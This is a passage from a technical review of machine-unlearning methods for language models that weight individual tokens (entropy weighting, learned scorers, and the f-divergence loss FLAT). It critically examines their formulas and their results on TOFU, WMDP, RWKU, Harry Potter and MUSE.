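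They tested this against the hand labels from Yang and colleagues, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random key token gets a higher weight than a random other token. Guessing would score 0.5. The weights of WGA and TNPO scored no better than guessing. The weight 1 − p scored 0.66, and entropy beat every alternative by at least 0.06.

This advantage depends on the labels. When Koh and colleagues had a model restate each answer as a short phrase and used those phrases as labels, the AUC fell to 0.58 for entropy and 0.54 for 1 − p. Yüce and colleagues used a third set of labels and found that entropy, a likelihood-based importance weight and a rule that selects nouns all scored 0.67 to 0.68. The difference may be small partly because TOFU models have memorized their answers. When a token's probability is 0.99, entropy can range only from 0.06 to 0.17, so it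 depends largely on likelihood. The labels are also debatable. In an answer about how to advise aspiring writers, the human labellers included "draw lessons from", but the automatic method left it out.

### Earlier ways of choosing tokens

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* divides each forget answer into unwanted words, which contain the private or copyrighted information, and general words, and aims to unlearn only the unwanted ones. According to Yüce and colleagues, a language model provides the labels. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) trains two assistant models on different parts of the data and selects tokens by the difference between their predictions. FUNDIAL, another earlier method, picks out nouns with a grammar parser, but some of these, such as "author", only repeat words from the question. The newer methods use the model being unlearned to identify tokens, so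 they need no annotator or assistant model. Two of them give tokens graded weights instead of a yes-or-no label.

*Unlearning What Matters* is partway between the two approaches. It uses a parser to mask every noun in the question and measures how much this changes the model's prediction of each answer token:

Δ_t = |log p(y_t | question, y_<t) − log p(y_t | masked question, y_<t)|

The importance score is 0.7 times Δ_t plus 0.3 times the entropy, with each rescaled from 0 to 1 within the answer. The method unlearns only the top 20% of tokens or uses the scores as soft weights. On TOFU's 10% split with Qwen-3-8B, selecting the top 20% raised NPO's retain-set ES from 0.49 to 0.64 and lowered its forget-set ES from 0.17 to 0.11. On WMDP with the same model, it lowered NPO's biosecurity accuracy only slightly, from 42.6% to 40.8%, but raised MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6%.

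Selecting 20% of the tokens also removes most of the forgetting gradient, while the weight on the retain term stays at 0.1. Some of the better retention could come from weaker forgetting, although the lower forget-set ES suggests that the selection also helps. A random selection of the same size would separate these effects, but the ablations vary only how many tokens the method selects and how much entropy counts in the score. Selecting 20% worked best; at 60%, retain-set ES fell to about 0.63 and forget-set ES rose to about 0.13.

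### Entropy-guided token weighting

Koh and colleagues use entropy alone. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), gives token t of an n-token answer the weight

w_t = n · H_t / Σ_j H_j

and uses it in a weighted GA loss, alongside ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −log p(retain answer) + λ · Σ_t w_t · log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Training treats w_t as a constant when computing the gradient. The weights in an answer always add up to n, so the method redistributes GA's weight across tokens without changing the total. For example, if five tokens have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.10, their weights are 0.13, 0.31, 0.19, 3.75 and 0.63. A temperature T flattens or sharpens the model's predictions before the entropy calculation, which changes how unequal the weights are.

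Because of this normalization, ETW also never reduces its push on an answer the model has forgotten. Consider a twelve-token answer whose key token has a probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.3, while the other eleven tokens each have an entropy of 0.05. The key token's weight is 4.2, and the push on its score, w(1 − p), is 0.21. If its probability falls to 0.01 and the remaining probability spreads over many names, giving an entropy of 4, its weight rises to 10.5 and the push to 10.4, about fifty times as strong. The other tokens' weights fall from 0.71 to 0.13, which protects the ordinary words. ETW therefore targets the forgetting better than GA, but it has no saturation weighting and pushes even harder than GA on forgotten key tokens.

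Even so, it did well on forget quality. The table shows forget quality on TOFU's 10% split, followed by the percentage loss of model utility:

| Forget loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.002 / 4.3% | below 0.001 / 4.4% | below 0.001 / 1.3% |
| NPO | 0.09 / 6.6% | 0.08 / 4.3% | 0.47 / 6.3% |
| WGA | 0.005 / 5.4% | below 0.001 / 2.6% | below 0.001 / 1.7% |
| SatImp | 0.001 / 5.3% | below 0.001 / 3.2% | below 0.001 / 2.5% |
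| GA on nouns only | 0.002 / 3.5% | below 0.001 / 5.0% | below 0.001 / 0.1% |
| ETW | 0.32 / 3.5% | 0.47 / 3.7% | 0.01 / 1.8% |

With the two smaller models, only NPO and ETW exceed the usual threshold of 0.05, and ETW reduces utility less. With Llama-2-7B, NPO exceeds the threshold but ETW does not, though NPO reduces utility more. On the 1% split, most methods exceed the threshold and ETW has no clear advantage.

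The tuning favours ETW somewhat. Koh and colleagues searched over λ for every method and also tuned ETW's temperature, but mostly kept the other losses' exponents at values from earlier papers. Larger forget sets needed a higher temperature, which made the unlearning milder. The researchers chose each method's settings by multiplying the utility loss by the negative logarithm of forget quality, so they tuned and tested the methods on the same scores.

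A more direct test measured the probability of the hand-labelled key tokens. On the 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B, the average was 0.957 before unlearning and 0.415 in the retrained model. ETW also reached 0.415, compared with 0.422 for WGA, 0.499 for SatImp and 0.568 for NPO. Averaged over the three splits, ETW's distance from the retrained model was 3.3%, while WGA and SatImp were both 18% away. With Llama-3.2-3B, ETW's distance was 9%, still the smallest. This is good evidence that ETW can imitate retraining on these tokens.

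The same test showed that forget quality can be high even when a model still predicts the key tokens. A TNPO run on the 1% split had a forget quality of 0.77, well above the threshold, although its key tokens still had an average probability of 0.97.

On WMDP, ETW was not clearly better than a simpler way of selecting tokens. Koh and colleagues used StableLM Zephyr 3B and compared the methods after unlearning had reduced MMLU accuracy from 45% to about 35%. Biosecurity accuracy was 36.5% with ETW, 37.3% with NPO and 39.8% with GA. Unlearning only the named entities found by a parser gave the same biosecurity accuracy as ETW and slightly lower cybersecurity accuracy.

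### Learning the weights from the retain data

Yüce and colleagues take a different approach. They call a token forget-specific if the model can stop producing it and still do as well as possible on the retain set. Structural tokens, such as "the" or "wrote", fail this test because the retain data need them. To formalize this, let R(θ) be the retain loss, R* its lowest possible value, ℓ_i the forget loss on token i and ℓ_min the lowest value that this loss can take on any token. The retain conflict of a set of tokens A is

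κ(A) = minimum over θ of [R(θ) − R* + Σ_{i in A} (ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_min)]

This is the unavoidable loss from forgetting the tokens in A while keeping the retain set. Calculating it for every token would require training a separate model for each one. Alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU) instead starts from the problem of jointly choosing the model's parameters and a fixed number of forget tokens to minimize the sum of the retain loss and the forget loss on the chosen tokens.

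Suppose that forgetting all the forget-specific tokens together has a conflict of at most ε, while forgetting any single structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ, with δ above zero. Adding a token to a set can never lower its conflict, so any selection that contains a structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ, and any selection of only forget-specific tokens has a conflict of at most ε. The selection with the least conflict therefore leaves out every structural token, provided the number to be chosen is not larger than the number of forget-specific tokens. If the two numbers are equal, the selection is exactly the set of forget-specific tokens.

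This proof holds only if the forget loss has a lower bound, which rules out plain GA. It also assumes that the two kinds of token separate cleanly and that the retain set is enough to tell them apart. Forgetting a decorative word such as "respectable" may not hurt performance on the retain set if no retain answer uses it, so the method could select the word even though it carries no fact. And if the forget set were computer code and the retain set encyclopedia text, the method could mistake ordinary programming syntax for content specific to the forget set.

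In practice, ATWU replaces the yes-or-no choice with a score between 0 and 1 for each token:

g_t = σ(v · h_t)

Here h_t is the model's internal vector at that token, v is a learned vector of the same length and σ is the logistic function from NPO. Since v starts at zero, every token begins with a score of 0.5. Two penalties shape the scores: one pushes them toward 0 or 1, and the other keeps their average near a chosen fraction ρ. The forget loss is a modified WGA loss,

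L_forget = Σ_t g_t · p_t^(β·g_t) · log p_t

Training alternates between the model and the scorer, with one scorer update for every five model updates. The model's parameters are fixed during a scorer update, so the retain loss is constant and gives the scorer no gradient. It can affect the scorer only through its effect on the model. Retain training keeps the probability of a word like "of" near 0.99, where p^β log p with β = 7 is only −0.009. The probability of a name can fall more easily, and at 0.85 the same expression is −0.052, so the scorer lowers the loss more by giving weight to the name.

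This would explain why the scorer cannot learn from the original model. Yüce and colleagues found that it located the facts in a model that had never seen the forget set, but not in one that had memorized everything. Unlearning was poor when they trained the scorer on the original model and then froze it, and when they updated it at every model step. Freezing a scorer taken from a finished ATWU run worked slightly better than learning the scores from scratch.

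### Attaching the scorer to NPO or DPO

WGA's loss is a sum over tokens, so a score can simply multiply each term. NPO needs more care because it compares the whole answer's log-likelihood with the reference model's. Take an answer with a log-likelihood of −10 before unlearning. If every score is 0.5, the weighted log-likelihood is −5, and NPO would calculate that the answer has become e^5, or about 148, times as likely as it was under the reference model, although nothing has changed. Yüce and colleagues correct this by multiplying the weighted sum by s = |y| / Σ_t g_t, where |y| is the number of tokens:

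log R_g = s · Σ_t g_t log p_t − log p_ref(y|x)

With all the scores at 0.5, s is 2 and R_g equals 1, so training starts as ordinary NPO. Differentiating as before gives token t the forget weight

w_t = s · g_t · 2R_g^β / (1 + R_g^β)

The factors s · g_t add up to the number of tokens in the answer. For four tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the factors are 3, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. The scores redistribute the unlearning effort among the answer's tokens, while the rest of the formula still reduces the total effort as the answer becomes less likely.

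In DPO, the weighted sum replaces only the log-likelihood of the rejected answer, because the preferred answer should remain ordinary language. The scale stays the same only when the scores are equal. The reference term has no token scores, so a change in the scores alone can move R_g away from 1. If the key token has a probability of 0.5 and the other three are at 0.99, the scores above give R_g = 0.26 before any forgetting. NPO's saturation factor then starts at 0.93 instead of 1 with β = 0.1, a small error, but at 0.67 with β = 0.5. SimNPO's version has no such scale correction, since it divides the weighted sum by the answer's length instead of the sum of the scores.

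On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, adding the scorer improved the net score defined below from 0 to 6.4 for DPO, from 8.5 to 18.9 for NPO and from 22.1 to 37.8 for SimNPO. WGA reached 51.9 without a scorer, so the choice of loss mattered more than the scorer.

### How ATWU did in tests

Yüce and colleagues tested whether the model could still give the facts when the questions were reworded. They asked it several paraphrases of each forget question, with and without retain examples in the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, and the worst result counted. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 440 sampled answers. In the table, forgetting is the percentage fall in this worst-case score and damage is the percentage fall in the average score on the retain questions. The net score is forgetting minus damage, with a minimum of zero.

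| Forget loss | TOFU 10%, Llama-3.1-8B: forgetting / damage / net | RWKU, Phi-3-Mini: forgetting / damage / net |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48.0 / 5.0 / 43.0 | 47.6 / 39.1 / 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 / 6.5 / 62.8 | 51.8 / 29.7 / 22.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 / 4.8 / 62.1 | 78.0 / 26.1 / 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 / 3.0 / 75.6 | 77.3 / 29.3 / 48.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 / 1.3 / 85.9 | not tested |
| ATWU | 95.2 / 3.5 / 91.7 | 81.4 / 22.7 / 58.7 |

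ATWU has the best net score on both benchmarks, and on TOFU it left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. However, RMU comes close on TOFU without selecting tokens. The RWKU results show that real knowledge is much harder to isolate, since every method in the table lowered the score on questions the model should still answer by more than a fifth.

ATWU also needs a reasonably large forget set. On TOFU's 1% split with the 8-billion-parameter model, its net score was 50.0, compared with 70.6 for DPO. Yüce and colleagues suggest that the split's 40 questions give the scorer too little to learn from. Each final result comes from a single run.

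ATWU's learned scores had an AUC of 0.75 against the token labels from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. Scores based on entropy or nouns had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.68, methods based on assistant models or changes in log-probability had 0.54 to 0.63, and saturation weighting had 0.33. ATWU did best, but given one token labelled as carrying the fact and one that isn't, it still ranks the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time.

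The most useful experiment combined different scores with different losses. These are the net scores on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B:

| Forget loss | No token scores | Learned scores | Labelled key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 24.8 | 27.2 | 39.5 |
| WGA | 41.5 | 58.5 | 86.2 |
| WGA with the score in the exponent | 41.5 | 78.1 | 86.2 |

Correct labels add about 15 points to GA and about 45 to WGA. Finding the right tokens therefore helps much more when the loss also stops lowering the probability of tokens the model has already forgotten. This supports the weaker evidence from the hand-labelled experiments with NPO. It also helps explain why ETW, which uses GA, had a net score of only 39.4 here, below WGA and well below NPO's 54.6. The goal also matters, because Koh and colleagues judged ETW by its similarity to a retrained model, while the net score rewards removing as much as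 possible.

The table also suggests that better token scores are not the main reason for ATWU's lead. With the ordinary WGA loss, the learned scores give 58.5, slightly less than the 60.7 that SatImp achieved with its simple likelihood formula. The remaining 20 points come from putting the score in the exponent. For a token with a score g of 0.5, a probability p of 0.5 and β = 7, this raises the factor from p^β = 0.008 to p^(β·g) = 0.088, making the update about eleven times stronger. Yüce and colleagues instead say the change softens the update on tokens with uncertain scores. Forgetting rose from 61.9 to 84.4 and damage from 3.4 to 6.3, as one would expect from a stronger update.

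This calculation assumes that training holds the weight fixed, as in WGA. Yüce and colleagues describe β as setting a target probability, which it would do only if the weight were not fixed. With β = 7, their value for TOFU, the target for a token with a score of 1 would be 0.87, and the model would still recite the answer. The model did forget, so the weight was presumably fixed.

### What selection costs

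ETW needs the least extra computation of these methods because it calculates entropy from predictions that training already produces. *Unlearning What Matters* needs another forward pass on each forget example with the nouns masked, although a developer could run these passes once before unlearning. ATWU adds only one vector, but it also requires scorer updates and several settings. Yüce and colleagues call the overhead minimal without giving timings. Training two assistant models, as in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, takes far more computation. Asking an outside model to label the tokens may be simpler, but it can mean sending someone else the private text that the developer has promised to erase.

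The need for retain data limits ATWU more seriously than the other methods. ETW also trains on retain data, but its weights don't depend on them. ATWU learns what to forget from the conflict with the retain set, so an unsuitable set can make it select the wrong tokens as well as retain poorly. RWKU supplies no retain set, so Yüce and colleagues used texts about ten other public figures. A developer removing hazardous biology would need retain texts that use the same scientific language without the dangerous content, or ATWU may select ordinary biology for forgetting.

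The fact can also survive in tokens with low weights. In an answer that identifies an author's father as an optometrist, ETW puts most of its weight on "Opt". The low weight on the rest of the word is probably harmless, since any model can complete it. But a fact can lie in a pronoun or an indirect description, which masking nouns may miss. *Unlearning What Matters* acknowledges that traces may remain and does not test whether adversarial prompts or retraining would bring the fact back.

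The evidence for ATWU is better on this point. On the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases and retain examples in the prompt recovered little, with the worst-case score falling from 99.5 to 4.8. However, neither attack trains the model on the forgotten subject, and a little fine-tuning on related data has revived suppressed knowledge in other unlearned models. A developer should therefore fine-tune an ATWU model on part of the forget set and check whether the rest returns.

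## How can an f-divergence replace the retain data and the reference model?

ATWU needs retain data to find the tokens worth forgetting, and most other losses need it to keep the model usable. A developer who must remove certain texts from a model may have no retain data, because the original training data may be unavailable and suitable substitutes are hard to collect. *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) proposes a loss for this situation called FLAT (forget data only loss adjustment). This is a different group from Wang, Zhou and colleagues, who proposed WGA.

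FLAT uses only the forget prompts, their original answers and a template answer, which is "I don't know" by default. An f-divergence determines how strongly to suppress the original answer and how strongly to teach the template. Leaving out the reference model saves the compute needed to run a second model. Wang, Wei and colleagues also argue that retain data can do harm, because different prompts often call for similar answers, so training on both the forget and retain data may blur the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep.

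### f-divergences and critics

An f-divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions, A and B, over the same set of answers. It depends on the ratio of the probabilities that A and B give to each answer y:

Div_f(A‖B) = Σ_y B(y) · f(A(y)/B(y))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If A and B are identical, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative.

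Each choice of f gives a different divergence. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, which some retain terms use. Choosing f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The Pearson divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)². The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and, on the scale used here, has f(t) = t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2).

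This formula requires the probabilities A(y) and B(y), but often only samples from the two distributions are available. The variational form gets around this problem with the convex conjugate of f:

f*(u) = the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t

For the Pearson divergence, ut − (t − 1)² is largest at t = 1 + u/2, so f*(u) = u + u²/4. Taking the conjugate a second time gives f back, which means that f(t) is the largest value of ut − f*(u) over all u. Now put t = A(y)/B(y), write g(y) for the u chosen at answer y, and multiply by B(y). The ratio disappears, and summing over the answers gives

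Div_f(A‖B) = the largest value, over all functions g, of [average of g(y) under A − average of f*(g(y)) under B]

Both averages can be estimated from samples. The function g is called a critic because it scores answers. The expression is large when g gives high scores to answers from A and low scores to answers from B. Its value never exceeds the true divergence, whichever critic is used. The best critic is g(y) = f′(A(y)/B(y)), where f′ is the derivative of f.

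For example, suppose A gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The ratios of A to B are 2 and 1/3, so the Pearson divergence is 0.4 × 1² + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 0.67. A critic that scores the answers 1 and −1 reaches 0.55. The best critic scores them 2 and −1.33 and reaches 0.67.

### FLAT's loss

In FLAT, A contains the forget prompts with template answers, and B contains the same prompts with their original answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues set out to maximize the divergence between the two. They summarize each answer by the mean probability of its tokens:

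P_e = (1/|y_e|) Σ_t p(y_e,t | x, y_e,<t) for the template answer y_e

P_f = (1/|y_f|) Σ_t p(y_f,t | x, y_f,<t) for the forget answer y_f

A fixed function g* turns this mean into the critic's score. Putting one pair of answers into the variational form and reversing the sign, so that training can minimize the result, gives

L_FLAT = −g*(P_e) + f*(g*(P_f))

The paper works this out for four divergences. In simplified form the losses are:

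| Divergence | g*(v) | f*(u) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | tanh(v)/2 | u | [tanh(P_f) − tanh(P_e)]/2 |
| KL | v | e^(u−1) | e^(P_f−1) − P_e |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[2/(1 + e^(−v))] | −log(2 − e^u) | log[(1 + e^(P_f))/2] + log[(1 + e^(−P_e))/2] |
| Pearson | v | u²/4 + u | P_f + P_f²/4 − P_e |

With the KL version, the loss is 0.990 − 0.5 = 0.49 when the forget answer has a mean probability of 0.99 and the template has a mean of 0.5. If training changes the means to 0.3 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.497 − 0.9 = −0.40. It can't fall below −0.63, its value at P_f = 0 and P_e = 1. The other three losses also have lower limits, because both means lie between 0 and 1. Like WGA, FLAT therefore avoids GA's unbounded loss without a reference model.

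### What the gradient does

The mean probability of the forget answer has the gradient

∇P_f = (1/|y_f|) Σ_t ∇p_t = (1/|y_f|) Σ_t p_t · ∇log p_t

and the same formula holds for P_e with the template's tokens. By the chain rule,

gradient of L_FLAT = c_f · (1/|y_f|) Σ_t p_t · ∇log p_t − c_e · (1/|y_e|) Σ_t p_t · ∇log p_t

where the first sum runs over the forget answer and the second over the template. The factor c_f is the derivative of f*(g*(P_f)) with respect to P_f, and c_e is the derivative of g*(P_e) with respect to P_e. The forget weight on a token is thus c_f · p_t/|y_f|. That is WGA with α = 1, divided by the answer's length and multiplied by c_f.

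Only the two factors depend on the divergence. They change as follows between the ideal start of training, with P_f = 1 and P_e = 0, and its ideal end, with P_f = 0 and P_e = 1:

| Divergence | c_f | c_f, start to end | c_e | c_e, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1/[2 cosh²(P_f)] | 0.21 to 0.50 | 1/[2 cosh²(P_e)] | 0.50 to 0.21 |
| KL | e^(P_f−1) | 1 to 0.37 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
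| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(1 + e^(−P_f)) | 0.73 to 0.50 | 1/(1 + e^(P_e)) | 0.50 to 0.27 |
| Pearson | 1 + P_f/2 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

These factors matter much less than p_t. If every token in a ten-token answer starts with probability 0.99 and one falls to 0.01, p_t reduces that token's weight to about a hundredth of its starting value, while the KL factor for the whole answer only falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Nearly all of FLAT's reweighting comes from averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms, and it would occur with any of the four divergences.

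As the model forgets, c_f falls with KL, Jensen–Shannon and Pearson, which adds a mild saturation weighting. With total variation, c_f rises, which partly cancels the saturation weighting that p_t provides.

The same p_t appears in the template term, where it is a drawback because it makes FLAT very slow to teach the model an answer that it would hardly ever have given. Ordinary training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so unlikely tokens get the largest increase. FLAT raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). For a template token with a probability of 0.001, the increase is proportional to about 0.001 instead of 0.999, before accounting for the length and the factor c_e.

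The mean probability P_e can hide this problem. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of its reply, "don't" 0.6 after "I", and "know" 0.95 after "I don't". P_e is then 0.52, even though the model would begin its reply with "I" only once in a thousand attempts. However, training on template answers is known to make models claim ignorance on unrelated questions, and learning the template slowly should reduce this side effect.

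### How FLAT differs from DPO

DPO can also train on these pairs. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that DPO sums the logarithms of the token probabilities, while FLAT averages the probabilities. FLAT also uses no reference model, and it applies a separate function to each answer, whereas DPO applies one function to the difference between the two.

Under DPO, learning the template can almost stop the forgetting, because the same weight multiplies the gradients for the template and the forget answer. In FLAT, the gradient for the forget answer does not depend on P_e, so learning the template can slow the forgetting only through the parameters the two answers share.

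Averaging also changes the balance between short and long answers. With a three-token template and a forty-token forget answer, each template token gets a weight of 1/3 and each forget token a weight of 1/40, apart from p_t and the two factors. This removes the length bias that Fan and colleagues found in NPO. It also makes each template token count about thirteen times as much as an equally likely forget token.

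### Does the theory support the loss?

Training does not change the divergence between A and B, although the derivation gives the impression that it pushes them apart. Both are distributions of data, made up of prompts that the developer has collected and answers that someone has written, so they do not depend on the model's parameters.

Training changes the critic. The language model's mean token probability provides the score for each pair, and the parameters adjust so that the score is high on template pairs and low on forget pairs. Minimizing FLAT's loss therefore finds the best critic that this model and g* can produce. This is a reasonable way to teach the model to prefer the template answer to the forget answer, but it does not show that the resulting weights strike the right balance between forgetting and general ability, because no term in the loss measures general ability.

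Even a perfectly trained model, with P_e = 1 and P_f = 0, would estimate the divergence poorly. No forget answer in the usual set-up is "I don't know", so A and B have no pair in common and the divergence takes its highest possible value. On the scales used here, that value is 1 for total variation, about 1.39 for Jensen–Shannon, and infinity for KL and Pearson. FLAT's critic reaches only 0.38 for total variation and Jensen–Shannon, 0.63 for KL, and 1 for Pearson.

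The reason is that g* is not the best critic, although the paper calls it the optimal variational function. The best critic is f′(A(y)/B(y)), which is 1 + log(A(y)/B(y)) for KL and 2(A(y)/B(y) − 1) for Pearson. It depends on how common an answer is in each data set, whereas FLAT's g*(v) = v just returns the model's mean token probability. Wang, Wei and colleagues credit their functions partly to f-GAN, a 2016 method that trains a generator of artificial data against a critic. f-GAN uses the functions as output activations, which keep the critic's raw score within the range where f* is defined but do not make it optimal. For total variation, for example, tanh(v)/2 keeps the score between −1/2 and 1/2.

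The paper also proves a convergence theorem. Let N be the number of forget examples, and let r, a number between 0 and 2, measure how rich the set of available critics is. With high probability, the difference between the true divergence and an estimate from the best available critic is at most of the order of

N^(−1/(r+2))

The error therefore shrinks at a rate between N^(−1/2) and N^(−1/4). For the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% split, these rates give an error between 0.16 and 0.40 times an unknown constant.

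This result concerns how accurately a divergence can be estimated from a sample. It does not bound how much knowledge remains in the model or how much damage the training does. Its assumptions also exclude the default set-up. They require the ratio A(y)/B(y) to lie between two positive constants, so every answer in one data set must be possible in the other. In the default set-up, one data set contains "I don't know" answers and the other contains biographical facts, so the ratio is either infinite or zero.

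FLAT has no term that requires the retain data or the reference model, so the f-divergence doesn't replace either one. The fading weight p_t is the main limit on the damage, and the experiments show whether it is enough.

### Harry Potter

Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the older models OPT-2.7B and Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter books and then tried to remove the text. The forget set had 400 passages of up to 512 tokens. They used the models from before fine-tuning in place of retrained ones.

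To measure forgetting, they gave each model the first 200 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one, using BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of overlapping wording. The forget gap combines the differences between these scores and those of the model that had not been fine-tuned, so it should be near zero. Perplexity on Wikitext, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well, and mean accuracy on nine standard benchmarks measured general ability. The table gives the gap, the perplexity and the accuracy in that order:

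| Model | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.53 / 15.6 / 47.6% | 3.66 / 9.0 / 56.2% |
| Not fine-tuned on the books | 0 / 14.3 / 46.9% | 0 / 8.7 / 56.0% |
| GA | 2.73 / about 10⁷¹ / 36.7% | 0.46 / 47.3 / 50.9% |
| NPO | 1.26 / 19.7 / 46.4% | 0.52 / 9.0 / 56.1% |
| DPO | 2.22 / 16.8 / 46.2% | 0.29 / 9.0 / 56.1% |
| FLAT, total variation | 1.40 / 15.6 / 46.8% | 0.21 / 9.0 / 55.9% |
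| FLAT, KL | 1.32 / 15.5 / 46.9% | 0.21 / 9.0 / 55.7% |

On OPT-2.7B, FLAT with KL lowered the BLEU score from 4.1 to about 1.3, below the 2.6 of the model that had not been fine-tuned. Its continuations were thus less like the books than those of a model without the extra training. FLAT's gap is hardly smaller than that of the model before unlearning, and the gap alone doesn't show whether a model forgot too much or too little. A copyright holder would probably welcome the low score, but by the standard of influence removal, it is about as far off as no unlearning.

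The result on Llama-2-7B is much better. BLEU fell from 4.0 to about 0.7, close to the target of 0.5, and general ability hardly changed. But this result depends on the length of the opening passage. With 50 tokens, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.04 before any unlearning, below the 0.09 of the model without fine-tuning, and with 300 tokens both scored 0.25. The test therefore shows clear memorization in the Llama model only at the length used for the main results, and to a lesser degree at 100 tokens. OPT-2.7B shows it at all four lengths.

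Differences in learning rate also weaken the comparison of methods. FLAT had its own rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the other methods used the rates from their original papers. A small learning rate protects general ability under any loss, which may explain some of the contrast with GA.

### TOFU

On TOFU, all methods used the same learning rate for a given model, so the comparison is fairer. Wang, Wei and colleagues report only the 1% split. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

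| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retain set | Probability of forget answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.000004 | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1 | 0.627 | 0.983 | 0.180 |
| GA | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.901 | 0.357 |
| NPO | 0.007 | 0.632 | 0.895 | 0.366 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 0.636 | 0.885 | 0.873 |
| FLAT, total variation | 0.054 | 0.637 | 0.883 | 0.531 |
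| FLAT, KL | 0.029 | 0.639 | 0.875 | 0.759 |
| FLAT, Jensen–Shannon | 0.054 | 0.636 | 0.886 | 0.518 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 0.054 | 0.637 | 0.886 | 0.509 |

The paper counts a forget quality above 0.01 as significant forgetting, while Zhang and colleagues required 0.05, which three of the FLAT runs barely pass. The differences between methods are also small. With 40 questions, a forget quality of 0.054 corresponds to a gap of 12/40 between the two distributions of truth ratios, and NPO's 0.007 corresponds to a gap of 15/40.

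FLAT had the highest model utility, slightly above the level before unlearning. But the ROUGE score on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.88, a little lower than after GA or NPO. Higher scores on real authors, including the probability of correct answers, offset this drop in the utility measure.

The most worrying result is in the last column, which gives the average probability per token of the answers the model was supposed to forget. After FLAT this was still between 0.51 and 0.76, compared with 0.18 in the retrained model and about 0.36 after GA or NPO. By this measure, FLAT forgot less than GA on this model, and it did not clearly retain more. GA did not collapse here, probably because the 1% split is small enough that training ends before it does much damage.

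On OPT-2.7B, FLAT preserves retained knowledge better than GA or NPO. The probability of correct answers about retained authors was 0.83 before unlearning and fell to 0.41 with GA, 0.50 with NPO, and between 0.77 and 0.81 with FLAT. However, the forget answers kept a probability of 0.57 to 0.67 under FLAT, compared with 0.20 in the retrained model. GA combined with ordinary training on retain data gave 0.69 on the retained authors and 0.17 on the forget answers. This combination reduced retention a little more than FLAT did but produced much more forgetting, so the retain data were useful on this model.

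The results on OPT-2.7B also show how gently FLAT teaches the template. Ordinary training on "I don't know", together with retain data, reduced ROUGE on the forget set to 0.06, but it also cut ROUGE on the retain set from 0.75 to 0.40, probably because the model had begun to refuse questions about authors it should have remembered. With FLAT, ROUGE was about 0.5 on the forget set and 0.7 on the retain set. These scores are consistent with a loss that barely raises the probability of unlikely template tokens, although weaker forgetting in general would produce similar scores.

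### MUSE

The news articles in MUSE are a harder test, and here the choice of divergence mattered a great deal:

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy score | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO with training on retain data | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
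| FLAT, Jensen–Shannon | 1.9 | 36.2 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| FLAT, total variation | 1.7 | 13.6 | 45.4 | 31.8 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 1.6 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 0.2 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |

FLAT's best result overall came from the Jensen–Shannon version. Without any retain data, it kept almost as much knowledge as NPO did with retain data, and its knowledge of the forget set was much closer to the retrained model's. Total variation forgot more and kept somewhat less. KL and Pearson destroyed knowledge the model should have kept, much as GA and plain NPO did.

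This contradicts the paper's discussion of its ablations, where Wang, Wei and colleagues write that the four divergences perform about equally well and that KL is the most consistent across data sets and models. Both claims are fair for Harry Potter and roughly fair for TOFU, but on MUSE, KL gave the worst result of the four. The paper's table marks Pearson's retained-knowledge score of 0.2 as satisfactory because the criterion requires only a nonzero score.

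The gradients may explain this. At the ideal end of training, c_f is about twice c_e for total variation and Jensen–Shannon, equal to it for Pearson, and only 0.37 of it for KL. KL and Pearson therefore put relatively more weight on the template once forgetting is well under way. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything would score near zero on both knowledge tests, but so would a model that writes gibberish, so the scores cannot confirm this explanation. KL and Pearson also have larger factors overall, which would amount to a higher learning rate under plain gradient descent, but AdamW, the optimizer used on the other two benchmarks, largely cancels a change of scale. The differences could also be due to chance, since there is only one result for each divergence.

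The four losses look equally sensible on paper, but two of them ruined the model. A developer who has only forget data would need some other data, at least for testing, to notice this and choose between the losses.

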